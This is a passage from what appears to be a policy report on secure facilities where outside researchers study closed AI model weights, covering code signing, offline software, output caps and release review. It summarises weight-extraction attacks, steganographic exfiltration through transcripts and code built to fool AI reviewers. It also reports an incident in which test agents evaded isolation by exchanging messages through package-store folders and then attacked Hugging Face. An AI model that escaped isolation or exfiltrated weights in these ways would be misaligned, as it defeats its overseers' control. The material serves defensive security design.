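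Thiergart and colleagues extend the signing rule to the individual operations that run on the GPUs. They also want to prevent someone from combining harmless operations into a harmful sequence, such as reading a matrix, compressing it and saving it as a result. One option is to approve whole sequences, and another is to merge several operations into one that reviewers have checked. Today's tools don't fit this well because PyTorch and vLLM often compile GPU routines when a program starts. The facility would have to compile, test and sign those routines in advance for every model and configuration.

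The draft also bans interactive coding environments, such as notebooks, from weight enclaves. A notebook runs each line as soon as someone enters it, before anyone else can check it. An insider, an outsider with a stolen login, or an AI agent working for a researcher could misuse this.

Incoming data has to wait in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors scan it, and people review at least a sample of what the detectors flag. These checks cover anything an AI model might read, including test questions, prompts, code and configuration files. The threats are poisoned training data, text that gets past a model's safeguards, and code written to fool an AI reviewer. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

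These detectors would constantly flag safety researchers' test sets, which are full of the attacks that the detectors look for. The facility needs a way to admit such files knowingly, for example by encrypting them and allowing only the model under test to receive them. Otherwise a reviewer has to decide each time whether a file of 5,000 jailbreaks is an attack or a researcher's test set.

### Exploratory research under these rules

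Interpretability researchers often can't predict what code they will need later the same day. In the sandbagging game, for instance, the probes gave elevated scores to a harmless model that overused double negatives. A researcher who notices this wants to find out at once what the probe is responding to, and each check takes a few new lines of code. If every change needs a day's review, a team gets 20 attempts in 20 working days, whereas one person working in a notebook might make that many in a morning.

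Developers' own staff run into this problem. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a research cluster that blocks outgoing traffic except to approved internet addresses, and says that research can require rapid infrastructure changes and that exceptions to the rules are sometimes vital. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether their checks on sequences of operations are feasible for interpretability.

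Researchers can do much of the debugging elsewhere, on an open model with a similar design. Kimi K2 would be a natural choice for the reference model. The facility could also keep a copy of the open model on its wider network, where the draft allows unreviewed code, so researchers can test against the same software versions as in the weight enclave. Testing on the open model removes most ordinary bugs, but it doesn't help when the closed model does something unexpected, which is what the researchers came to study.

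Many experiments don't need new code if the facility offers a menu of approved operations. Staff test and sign one program, and researchers supply only its settings, such as prompts, layers, token positions and steering vectors. vLLM-Lens already works much like this, because each request carries its own instructions. The menu should also let researchers swap in activations from another prompt, switch off neurons, compute gradients for a chosen output and train probes. That would cover most of the published work on probes and steering, and much of circuit tracing through neurons. The menu must restrict where researchers can insert and record values, or someone could use it to read out the weights column by column.

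A sandboxed notebook gives researchers more freedom because they can analyse activations with any code they like. The notebook runs on the wider network, on a machine that holds no weights, and sends requests from the menu to the weight enclave, which returns the activations. The draft limits the data that can leave the weight enclave, so this is practical only for small recordings, such as activations from one layer at the last token of each reply. A notebook inside the enclave would avoid the limit but break the ban on interactive coding.

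The remaining option is to review code faster. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes an approach for military software that could be adapted. Once a system meets the most critical requirements, AI agents would continuously attack it to find weaknesses, and officials would not work through the rest of the checklist. For research code, automated tests and an AI reviewer could handle the first pass, and a person could approve anything that writes files or reads weights directly. If each change took an hour to review, a team could make perhaps 120 changes in 20 days. But Carroll warns that people may trust automated checks too much, and the SL5 draft warns that attackers can design code to deceive AI reviewers.

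At level 5, the menu combined with an open model on the wider network seems the most realistic basis, with fast review for anything the menu lacks. A facility that aims only for level 3 could reasonably allow notebooks next to the weights and rely on logs, the air gap and checks at the exit. This is closer to Volkov and colleagues' proposal to let visitors work freely inside a guarded room.

### The parts of an offline software stack

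Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's system is a useful model because it serves both connected and classified networks. When someone on an unclassified network installs a Python package, a program called Nexus fetches it from the public index and keeps a copy. The daily transfer then takes the whole collection to the classified side. The lab mentions no separate review of each package in its notice to users, which may partly explain why the transfer is so quick. A facility that follows the SL5 draft would have to add screening.

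A facility could also restrict the collection to approved packages. Ecosyste.ms' *Nexus Allowlist* describes a tool that makes Nexus offer only named Python and R packages. Packages on the list could still be unsafe, since an attacker may tamper with a popular one.

*WEAVE Environment & WEAVE Badging Program* (Muryanto, 2025) describes how a team at the laboratory builds and tests a shared set of tools, including PyTorch, on an unclassified network. The team sends the results to the other networks, including the classified one, then installs and tests everything again on each and rebuilds the documentation there. Anyone who wants to add a tool supplies the commands to install and test it and a link to its documentation. Visiting teams could send a facility the same information a month or two before they arrive.

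A malicious package could try to steal the signing key during its build. To prevent this, Spack, the package manager that Livermore's team uses, builds public releases on protected machines that accept only reviewed code. Intermediate keys sign the packages at each stage, and a final job adds the official signature outside the build environments. The signature proves where a package came from, but the source may still contain malicious code that reviewers missed.

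A complete stack has at least these parts:

| Part | Common choice | What to prepare before a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Nexus | All dependencies for several version combinations, plus compilers |
| Container images, which bundle a program with its libraries | Apptainer or Docker | One tested image per research tool, with every version fixed |
| GPU drivers | Nvidia's | A version that supports the newest image, and a spare server for testing upgrades |
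| Job scheduler | Slurm | A short queue for quick tests, so they don't wait behind training runs |
| Code hosting and automated tests | GitLab | Machines that test code and pass it on for signing |
| Experiment tracking | MLflow | A local server, since some popular trackers send results to a website by default |
| Models and datasets | Copies of Hugging Face repositories | Offline settings, so that programs don't stop while trying to connect |
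| Documentation | Local web pages and source code | The exact versions installed, in a form that coding agents can search |

Container images solve much of the version problem because they contain the researcher's whole software environment, but they still depend on the host machine's GPU driver. kriyanshii and colleagues pinned their Python versions early and built everything on one stable operating-system image. An AI research facility will probably have to maintain several images, because a new model may need a version of vLLM released only days earlier.

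### How long approval takes

Approving one package is much quicker than approving a new system. American federal agencies require an authorization to operate before software can run on their networks. Atlantic Council writers report delays of 12 to 18 months. According to a playbook by government and industry specialists, cited in FedTech (2025), a first authorization takes six months to three years and sometimes costs more than $1.5 million per system.

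OpenAI's work with Los Alamos, another nuclear weapons laboratory, is closer to the case of an AI model brought in from outside. In January 2025, Los Alamos announced plans to use OpenAI's models on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 Nvidia GH200 chips. Keating (2026), in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reports that OpenAI staff arrived in May under armed escort, carrying the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases. By late August, the model was running on a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). This took seven months, on an existing machine and with strong support from both organizations. Users chat with the model from their desktops, which requires far less new software than research on its internals.

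| Source | What needed approval or transfer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | A public Python package already in the store | About one working day |
| Ober | A new library, with manual review | 3–4 weeks |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | A closed AI model on an existing supercomputer | 7 months from announcement to classified use |
| Atlantic Council | A military software system | 12–18 months |
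| FedTech | A system's first federal authorization | 6 months to 3 years |

A private facility may not need a federal authorization, but its approvals can be delayed for the same reasons. According to the Atlantic Council paper, the delays come from the lack of a shared standard, since one official may accept a risk that another rejects. In April 2025, the Department of Defense began trying to speed up the process with its *Software Fast Track Initiative*. In August 2026, Carroll found that reforms had still barely addressed the first half of the process. A facility can avoid some of these delays by publishing its criteria, naming the people who decide and setting a deadline for each kind of request.

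Slow approval can also make a site less secure. Ober notes that a disconnected system may run vulnerable software for months while it waits for the next update, and that frustrated developers smuggle in USB drives. The air gap doesn't protect against someone already at a keyboard, which matters in a facility full of visitors, so security fixes need their own fast approval process.

### Adapting tools to a developer's private code

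Public interpretability tools are usually written for models that have a known architecture, store their weights in a standard file format and run on Nvidia GPUs. A closed model may differ in all three ways. Its developer uses private code to serve it to customers and may run it on other chips. Google uses its own TPUs, and Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia GPUs.

On TPUs and Trainium, a compiler normally turns large parts of the model into a fixed program before the model runs. An ordinary Python hook can't interrupt that program, so to record an activation, an engineer has to make it one of the program's outputs and recompile. To steer the model, the engineer similarly adds the steering vector as an input and recompiles. Researchers can then change the vector without recompiling, but adding a new recording point requires another compilation.

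The developer's engineers have to write the adapter, because they are the only people allowed to read the serving code. That code contains valuable secrets even without the weights. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic notes that the precise order and layout of a model's mathematical operations are essentially its architecture. Similarly, OpenAI and Microsoft handled the deployment at Los Alamos themselves.

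The engineers can convert the model to run in vLLM or PyTorch on Nvidia GPUs. They have to rename and rearrange the weights, rewrite the model's calculations and reproduce exactly how the original system prepares text. Visitors can then use tools they already know. The converted model may behave slightly differently, so the engineers should compare its expert routing and activations, as well as its final text, with the original's.

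Alternatively, they can add recording and steering to the private serving code. Visitors then study the system that customers use, but only through the functions the engineers had time to build. This is probably less work for a short visit focused on probes. Conversion makes more sense if several teams will study the model or if they need gradients, which serving code rarely supports.

Either way, the developer builds the tool that auditors will use to examine its model. Auditors can catch honest mistakes with two simple tests. If they record the activations at one layer and put them back unchanged, the model's answer should stay the same. If they replace all the activations at that layer with those from another prompt of the same length, the model's next-token scores should match the scores it gives for the other prompt. A dishonest developer could still build an adapter that passes both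 tests, so independent reviewers should inspect the code if the audit's result matters enough. Auditors should send the developer a list of the values they need well before they arrive, and the developer should keep an engineer available throughout the visit.

### Coding agents, judges and other models inside

AI agents now write much of the code for AI research, and a visiting team would work far more slowly without them. Commercial assistants run on their developers' servers, which cannot be reached from an air-gapped network, so the facility has to host its own. Demand may be high; a computing director at Los Alamos told Keating that it was immediately overwhelming when o3 arrived there.

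An open model is the simplest choice. It also avoids the filters of commercial services, which can block legitimate work. According to MINT Research, such filters blocked Hugging Face's own investigation after the break-in there, and its staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model they could run themselves. Small models may be good enough. In August 2026, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash Outshines Pro, The Biggest GitHub Crawl Yet* reported that DeepSeek's smaller model outperformed the company's flagship after a new round of fine-tuning.

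The model under study shouldn't be used as the coding assistant, even though this would save GPUs, because it might be hiding what the code is meant to find. An open model is also risky because nobody can inspect hundreds of gigabytes of weights for a hidden trigger. The assistant should therefore run in a confined environment on the wider network, and its code should go through the same tests and signing as all other code before it reaches the weight enclave.

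The number of extra GPUs depends mostly on how many agents run at once. If twelve researchers each run three coding agents, and each agent's conversation is 50,000 tokens long, the agents need a cache for 1.8 million tokens. This takes about 1 TB if the assistant has the same shape as the reference model and the eight GPUs that share each layer each keep a copy of the cache. One copy of the model on 16 H100s at 4 bits leaves 558 GB for the cache, so the facility needs two copies, which use 32 H100s.

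| Use | H100s, full service | H100s, minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 32 | 8 |
| Judge model that grades replies | 16 | Shares the coding agents' GPUs |
| Open model for testing research code | 16 | Uses a small model on the server below |
| Small graders, classifiers and other auxiliary models | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 72 | 16 |

The supporting models could thus take up more GPUs than the model under study, which needs 16 to 32. Using the minimum number of GPUs for them would mean a lot of waiting. At 4 bits, GLM-5.2 would just fit on eight H100s, leaving room for only four or five such agents at a time if its cache is as compact as Kimi K2's. A smaller assistant would leave room for more agents.

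The judge is the easiest place to cut compute, because it can run overnight. A judge the size of the reference model needs at least 22 GPU-hours to read 100,000 transcripts of 5,000 tokens each, or about an hour and a half on 16 GPUs. Cutting compute for coding agents is more likely to be a mistake, because visitors stay only a few weeks and lose working time whenever they wait for an agent.

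## Getting results out of the facility

A visiting team needs to take its findings home, but any file that leaves the facility could contain part of the model. The weights are hundreds of thousands of times larger than a typical folder of charts and tables, so a limit on outgoing data can prevent most theft. People then have to check whatever fits under the limit.

### How outputs can reveal weights

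The last layer is the easiest part of a model to recover from its outputs. This layer is a matrix W that turns the final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the reference model, assuming Kimi's vocabulary, W turns 7,168 activations into about 160,000 scores. Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same 7,168 columns of W.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this fact against commercial models:

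1. They sent a model many random prompts and collected the list of scores for each.
2. They counted how many of the lists were independent, meaning that no combination of the others could produce them. Once there are more prompts than the model's width, this count stops rising and equals the width.
3. The same calculation gave them W multiplied by an unknown square matrix, which is the whole layer except for how its columns are mixed.

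"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the last layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The attack also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200, and the paper estimates that recovering that model's whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. The interfaces showed only the highest probabilities, but let users raise or lower the score of chosen tokens, which was enough to work out the rest. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

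Hiding the probabilities doesn't fully solve the problem. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) extracted a small model's last layer, again up to an unknown mixing, from only its output tokens. If a user can adjust the tokens' scores, the point where the output switches from one token to another reveals the difference between their original scores.

Token probabilities also contain information about the input. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses them to recover a hidden prompt. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that even the top 20 scores, which several commercial interfaces show, can reveal details of the input that the user didn't ask about.

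Ordinary text can leak secrets too, according to *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026). A secret in the prompt slightly changes the probability of every word in the answer, even if the answer is about something else. Someone with the weights can try each candidate secret and see which one makes the answer most likely. The developer has the weights, so auditors who give it transcripts may also reveal test instructions they wanted to keep private.

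Activations and gradients reveal weights more directly. If a matrix W inside the model computes y = Wx, the gradient of the first number in y with respect to x is the first row of W. If W has 7,168 columns, recordings of x and y for 7,168 sufficiently varied tokens are enough to solve for all of W, apart from rounding errors, without specially chosen inputs. Carlini and colleagues mention earlier work that used gradients to copy a small two-layer network almost exactly, but say such methods don't scale to production language models.

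The last layer is only about 0.1% of the reference model, so a thief would gain little from it. Recovering it would take 7,168 lists of 160,000 scores, or 2.3 GB at 16 bits per score, which is exactly the size of the layer. In general, outputs can't reveal more bits of the weights than they themselves contain, so capping their size also limits what undiscovered extraction methods could recover.

### A cap on outgoing data

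Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* made an early case for such a cap. Weights are much larger than emails or source code, so a limit on uploads might stop even a thief with complete control of the servers. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* announced that the company had introduced preliminary limits on outgoing traffic. Anthropic expected to lower them until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed.

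The main safeguard against theft of the weights in the SL5 draft is a limit on how much data can leave the weight enclave per second. Hardware at the enclave's boundary enforces the limit, and it keeps working even if an attacker controls all the software inside. Thiergart and colleagues let each organisation set the limit according to the size of its model. Data too large for the link has to leave on encrypted physical media.

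The reference model's weights take up 1 TB at 8 bits. At 1 MB per second, copying them out would take just under 12 days. The cap has to be about 32 KB per second for this to take a year.

A thief can reduce the amount of data to move by compressing the weights first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that a stolen copy doesn't have to work immediately, because the thief can repair it with further training. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter and retrained it on a billion tokens. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by only 1.6%.

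| Reference model at | Size | Time to leave at 1 MB per second | Cap that makes it take a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2 TB | 23 days | 63 KB per second |
| 8 bits | 1 TB | 12 days | 32 KB per second |
| 4 bits | 594 GB | 7 days | 19 KB per second |
| 1.15 bits | 144 GB | 40 hours | 4.6 KB per second |
| 0.1 bits | 12.5 GB | 3.5 hours | 0.4 KB per second |

The last row is speculative. Brown and colleagues suggest that 0.1 bits might be enough for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but they infer this from how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not from tests of a working model. Even 1.15 bits may be too low for some models. A 7-billion-parameter model they compressed to 1.52 bits and retrained on much less text scored 48.5% on the same test, where guessing gives 25%. Still, a cautious facility would assume 1.15 bits is possible and set the cap below 5 KB per second.

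Most research results can still get through a cap that low, but large recordings can't:

| Output | Size | At 32 KB per second | At 4.6 KB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe or steering vector | 14 KB | Under 1 second | 3 seconds |
| 1,000 transcripts of 5,000 tokens | 20 MB | 10 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Activations for the last token of 3,000 replies, one layer | 43 MB | 22 minutes | 2.6 hours |
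| A sparse autoencoder with 1 million features | 29 GB | 10 days | 73 days |
| Activations for a million tokens, all layers | 874 GB | 10 months | 6 years |

The activations for a million tokens take up almost as much space as the whole model stored at 8 bits per weight. If the cap on outbound data were high enough for researchers to export those activations in a day, a thief could export the weights in little more than a day.

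Compressing transcripts before they leave would allow an even tighter cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models shrank text to about a tenth of its size, compared with a third for the common program gzip. The paper reports halving the model-compressed size with adapters trained on similar text. Reviewers can't read a compressed file, so a trusted program should do the compression after the review.

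The draft caps the transfer rate between the weight enclave and the wider network. Because of the air gap, files leave the building on physical media, so the facility needs a limit on their total size instead. If each project can take out 100 MB, a hundred projects can take out 10 GB. That is less than even the speculative 12.5 GB version of the model, so visitors couldn't smuggle it out in pieces.

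### Analysing data inside

Large recordings have to stay in the weight enclave, so the facility must provide everything researchers need to turn them into results, including storage, ordinary processors for statistics, plotting software and somewhere to write the paper. Thiergart and colleagues recommend processing outputs inside the weight enclave before sending them on, for example by averaging results or removing the model's reasoning from its replies. Safety researchers often want to study that reasoning, so the facility should keep the full replies inside and remove the reasoning only from the copies that leave.

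Some chart file formats store the coordinates of every point, so a scatter plot of a million activations could contain the underlying numbers. Releasing charts as fixed-size images avoids this.

Visitors should draft their paper inside the facility, so they know which results they need before they ask to take them out. FSRDC (2026), the handbook for American research centres that hold confidential census data, strongly discourages requests for intermediate results that won't appear in a paper or talk. Such requests take up reviewers' time and make it more likely that a combination of tables will identify someone.

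### What can leave, and how

A facility could sort outputs into three groups:

| Treatment | Outputs | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check | Test scores, charts, short transcripts | Dangerous instructions, personal data, hidden data |
| Full review | Probe weights, steering vectors, feature descriptions, code, a few rounded token probabilities | Trade secrets, training text, anything that helps someone misuse a stolen copy |
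| Never leaves | Weights, adapters, raw activations, gradients, full lists of token scores, autoencoders, training data | – |

The middle group is the hardest to judge. A probe has only 7,168 weights, but their number reveals the model's width. A steering vector that switches off refusals would be useful to anyone who stole the model later. Feature descriptions are plain text but may contain passages from the training data, and code may include the names of parts of an unpublished design.

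Britain's Office for National Statistics has a stricter rule. Researchers who use machine learning on its confidential data can take out tables, charts, reports and code, but no model files. Applied literally, this rule would stop a team from releasing even a small probe. That seems excessive for an AI facility, where other researchers may want to test the probe on the next version of the model.

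A release could go as follows:

1. The researcher puts the files in a release folder, with the code that produced them, the model version and a note on what each file shows. FSRDC rejects badly documented requests outright, so a good template saves time.
2. A program removes hidden metadata, converts the files to simple formats and rounds the numbers to the precision the paper needs. It also adds their size to the project's total. FSRDC tracks output cumulatively too, so researchers can't avoid closer review by splitting a large request.
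3. Another program reruns the code for any probe or steering vector and checks that it gets the same numbers. This makes it much harder to disguise stolen weights as a probe.
4. A reviewer reads the text and looks at the charts. Outputs in the middle group also go to a second reviewer who understands interpretability.
5. The developer has a fixed time, such as two working days, to object on grounds that both sides agreed before the visit.
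6. Staff copy the approved files to new media, log a digital fingerprint of each and send them to the researcher. If they reject a file, they record the reason.

Transcripts need their own check because someone could hide data in the choice of words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes measuring how likely the model was to produce each token. Hidden data makes the text deviate from what the model would normally write, so the measurement gives an upper limit on how much data a transcript could hide. The check requires running the transcripts through the reference model again, with any steering repeated. This takes at least 13 GPU-minutes for 1,000 transcripts of 5,000 tokens each.

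The procedure also has to cover paper and conversation. FSRDC (2024) applies its review to notes, programs and written summaries. Researchers at these centres can't take out handwritten notes, email results from memory, or discuss unreleased results outside, even with approved members of their own team. An AI facility could adopt the same rules. A visitor who has learned the model's width or number of layers will still remember it, so the developer has to rely on a non-disclosure agreement to protect secrets short enough to memorise.

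### How long review takes

| Research centre | What it reviews | Time |
|---|---|---|
| FSRDC | Results from census data | At least 6 weeks |
| FSRDC | Code | At least 1 week, or several weeks for a large amount |
| ONS | Results | 5 to 10 working days or more |
| RDC | Results from health data, on site | Up to 5 days |
| RDC | Results from health data, through its automated system | Hours |

The two ONS figures come from undated bulletins. In one, ONS gave its staff 5 working days and restarted the count each time a researcher answered a question from them. In the other, ONS asked researchers to allow at least 10 working days because of high demand. The health-data figures come from a copy of RDC's *Disclosure Review Policies and Procedures* archived in 2012.

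Six weeks would be too slow for a team with 20 working days of access. The team would leave before it received its first results, so it couldn't ask outside colleagues for advice on them or run a follow-up experiment. An AI facility should be able to work faster than a census centre, because it mainly protects model weights, which are far too large to fit in a table. Census reviewers have to check the sample behind every figure, because a table based on a few people or companies could reveal information about them.

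FSRDC also has a faster route for researchers who release only whether an effect is positive or negative and whether it is statistically significant. An AI facility could similarly let a team release a finding such as "the probe beat chance on two of three tests" the same day, and the exact scores later.

Simple rules also help. ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* describes how ONS used to have three levels of clearance, each permitting different uses of the results. As requests grew in number and complexity, ONS replaced the three levels with one. Researchers can keep results cleared under the new system indefinitely and share them in line with the project's purpose. An AI facility should likewise avoid releasing files that visitors may show to some people but not others.

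### Findings that outsiders cannot reproduce

Suppose a team reports that a probe detected deception in a closed model. Outsiders can't tell whether the probe instead detected a harmless pattern, like the double negatives that misled the blue team in the sandbagging game. They have to trust the team, because they can't load the model and the team can't publish the activations that would settle the question.

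Good records at least let someone else check the result inside the facility. FSRDC requires researchers to keep the programs, logs and documentation that lead from the original data to each published figure, in enough detail for other authorised researchers to repeat the work. It keeps each project's files available for two years and then moves them to tape. After peer review, ONS can reopen a closed project with all its files unchanged so that researchers can answer a referee's questions.

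The records for an AI model must include its exact weights. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need to keep access to the same version after the developer replaces it, so that others can replicate their results. An encrypted copy of the reference model takes 2 TB, which is cheap to store. The facility should also keep the container image and a record of how the software divided the model across GPUs, since both can slightly change the activations.

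A second team can then repeat the work. It learns most if it receives the question and a description of the method but writes its own code, since rerunning the first team's code would repeat any mistakes in it. This takes another visit and another round of approvals. In a quicker version, the second team spends a few days running the original code on new prompts of its own, which would show whether a probe works only on the texts the first team chose.

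Researchers can also repeat the method on an open model and publish everything, including the activations. If a probe for deception gives many false alarms on Kimi K2, readers have good reason to doubt its results on a closed model of similar design. If it works well on Kimi K2, readers know the method is sound but still don't know whether the closed model is deceptive.

Where possible, the best remedy is to turn the finding into something outsiders can test with ordinary queries. Cyberey and colleagues did this when they used first names to demonstrate a bias that steering had revealed. A team that finds a hidden trigger could publish the prompt that sets it off, unless that would help people misuse the model. Outsiders need to test such findings soon, because the developer may change or withdraw the public version of the model.

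### The developer's power to redact

A developer has good reasons to remove some things from a report, such as details of its design or instructions for getting past its safeguards. But it could also remove an embarrassing result, or delay the report until after the model's release. Charnock and colleagues also worry that developers may disclose only the runs that make a model look good.

The access agreement can limit this power. It should list the permitted grounds for redaction, set a deadline after which silence counts as approval, and let an independent reviewer settle disputes. The published report should show where the developer removed something and on what grounds. The team should also have the right to publish one of a few conclusions agreed in advance, for example that it found evidence of sandbagging, found none, or didn't have enough access to tell. These conclusions contain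 no secrets, so the developer would have no legitimate reason to block them.

The team can also protect the full report against undetected changes. Before the developer reads it, the facility computes a digital fingerprint of the report plus a long random number, and publishes the fingerprint. The random number stops anyone from using the fingerprint to test guesses about the report's contents. The fingerprint is 32 bytes, so it takes up almost none of the project's limit. If a regulator or court later obtains the full report and the random number, it can check whether anyone has altered the report.

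## Remote interfaces, on-site work and encrypted hardware as alternatives to an air gap

An air gap protects the weights but slows research, and developers can give outsiders deep access without one. They can let researchers send operations to the model over the internet or invite them to work on the developer's systems. They can also run the researchers' tests in encrypted hardware, which hides the weights from the researchers and the tests from the developer. These arrangements support different research methods and provide very different amounts of computing power.

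### Remote research interfaces

A commercial interface accepts and returns text, while a research interface also lets users run operations on the model's internals, on the servers that hold the weights, and returns the results. Bucknall and Trager recommended such interfaces for closed models in 2023, but the best-known working example, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), serves open ones. Northeastern University developed this free service with funding from the US National Science Foundation, and researchers with an American affiliation or collaborator can use it.

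They write their experiments with nnsight, and a typical one goes as follows:

1. The researcher writes Python code on an ordinary computer. The code might replace the output of layer 30 with the output from another prompt and save the scores for the next token.
2. nnsight turns the code into an intervention graph, a list of operations that records which ones depend on which, and sends it to NDIF.
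3. NDIF runs the prompt through a copy of the model that is already loaded, and carries out each operation when the computation reaches the right layer.
4. It returns the values that the researcher asked to save.

According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, a job can take a fraction of a second, so many researchers can share one copy of a model. They can develop a method locally on a small model and then send the same code to a large one. The service's staff maintain the server software, so users avoid the version conflicts that take up so much time behind an air gap.

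NDIF runs on H200 GPUs and older 48 GB A40s in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. NCSA's *Delta* lists eight servers with eight H200s each and 100 servers with four A40s each, but these totals are for the whole machine, which many other projects also use.

The largest model listed on NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. An unofficial copy of a later front page, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, lists DeepSeek R1 with 671 billion, about two thirds the size of the reference model. NDIF also mentions "DeepSeek-R1 models" in its own instructions, but that name covers much smaller versions too. The Llama model at 16 bits and DeepSeek R1 at 8 bits each fit on a single server with eight H200s. The reference model would fit on one such server at 4 bits but would need three at 16 bits, more than a third of the H200s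 in Delta.

According to NDIF, its users can read and change activations, compute gradients and read the model's parameters. This access is enough for probes, steering and circuit tracing through neurons. The service suits short jobs, but a project that needs dozens of GPUs for a week would have to run elsewhere.

### What a closed model would change

*Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) argued that closed models protect proprietary information but severely harm science, and presented NDIF's technology as part of a remedy. A developer of closed models could copy most of the design, but would have to add restrictions because NDIF has no reason to keep its models' weights secret. A closed version would have to remove access to the parameters and limit how much data each user can take away. It would also have to restrict where researchers can insert values, because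 otherwise someone could read out the weights column by column.

Intervention graphs help here because a program can inspect a list of known operations before running it, which is much easier than checking arbitrary Python code. But NDIF supports all basic PyTorch operations. That is far more freedom than a developer could safely allow, so someone would have to decide which combinations are harmless.

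The limit on outgoing data would rule out some experiments and change others. For the lie-detection probe trained on 3,000 replies, the researcher would have to download 12.9 GB to get every token's activations at one layer, but only 14 KB if the server trained the probe. Training a sparse autoencoder on a single layer requires 115 TB of activations, so the developer would have to run the whole training job on its side and provide the GPUs.

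Unlike an air-gapped machine, a remote interface has to be reachable from the internet, but the machines that serve a closed model to customers already answer requests from the internet. Most of the additional risk comes from what the new research operations reveal and from flaws in the software that runs them. A research interface may therefore be a reasonable risk for a model that the developer already sells, but it makes less sense for an unreleased model kept on an isolated network.

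Access agreements for such an interface should list the permitted operations, because the usual labels are ambiguous. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) counts reading activations as grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count full access to them as white-box. Tlaie and Farrell's paper also lists circuit tracing under grey-box access in the text but under white-box access in a caption. A researcher promised "grey-box access" could therefore plan steering experiments and then find that the interface returns only token probabilities.

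### Work at the developer's site

In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". By 2026, several developers were hosting outside evaluators on site. Visitors can in principle use any method that the company's staff can, with tools that already work on the model. Nobody has to convert the model to run on public software or wait for packages to cross an air gap.

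Most of the recent examples involve METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model generates before it answers).

METR also reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments of its own risks. In March, METR (2026) worked from an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and from other material Anthropic had shared. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted that review but did neither.

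Anthropic has since given outside evaluators much closer access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have "employee-like access", and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

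Three weeks later, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It had seen a private version of the company's risk report and extensive non-public data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including one awkward for the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

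| Case in 2026 | What the outsiders could use | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies, February–March | The most capable internal models, with raw reasoning | Some redactions, which METR noted where they mattered |
| Investigation at OpenAI, July–August | Transcripts, agents' messages, interviews, and a model for analysis | Could redact non-public information |
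| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| Assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, November | A private risk report and extensive non-public data | Redacted most of the key evidence |

In these cases, outsiders mostly studied documents, data and text written by models. Visitors with employee-like access can study activations and weights only if the company gives them the internal tools to do so. The announcement is encouraging for white-box research, but it does not yet describe any.

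The security of on-site work depends on the company's existing controls. If hundreds of employees can already run experiments on a model, six vetted visitors with the same permissions and monitoring add little risk. If only a handful of people can access the weights, the visitors may get less access than they need, or the company may have to loosen a restriction for them.

### The investigation at OpenAI

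The best-documented visit followed an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them managed to exchange messages by creating folders in the package store they installed software from, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face's systems. A secure facility also has a package store, so it should give each test its own read-only copy.

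METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an on-site investigation at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days there over three visits. They had agreed with the company on seven questions, such as how the agents had reasoned and whether the agents had tried to conceal their actions. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

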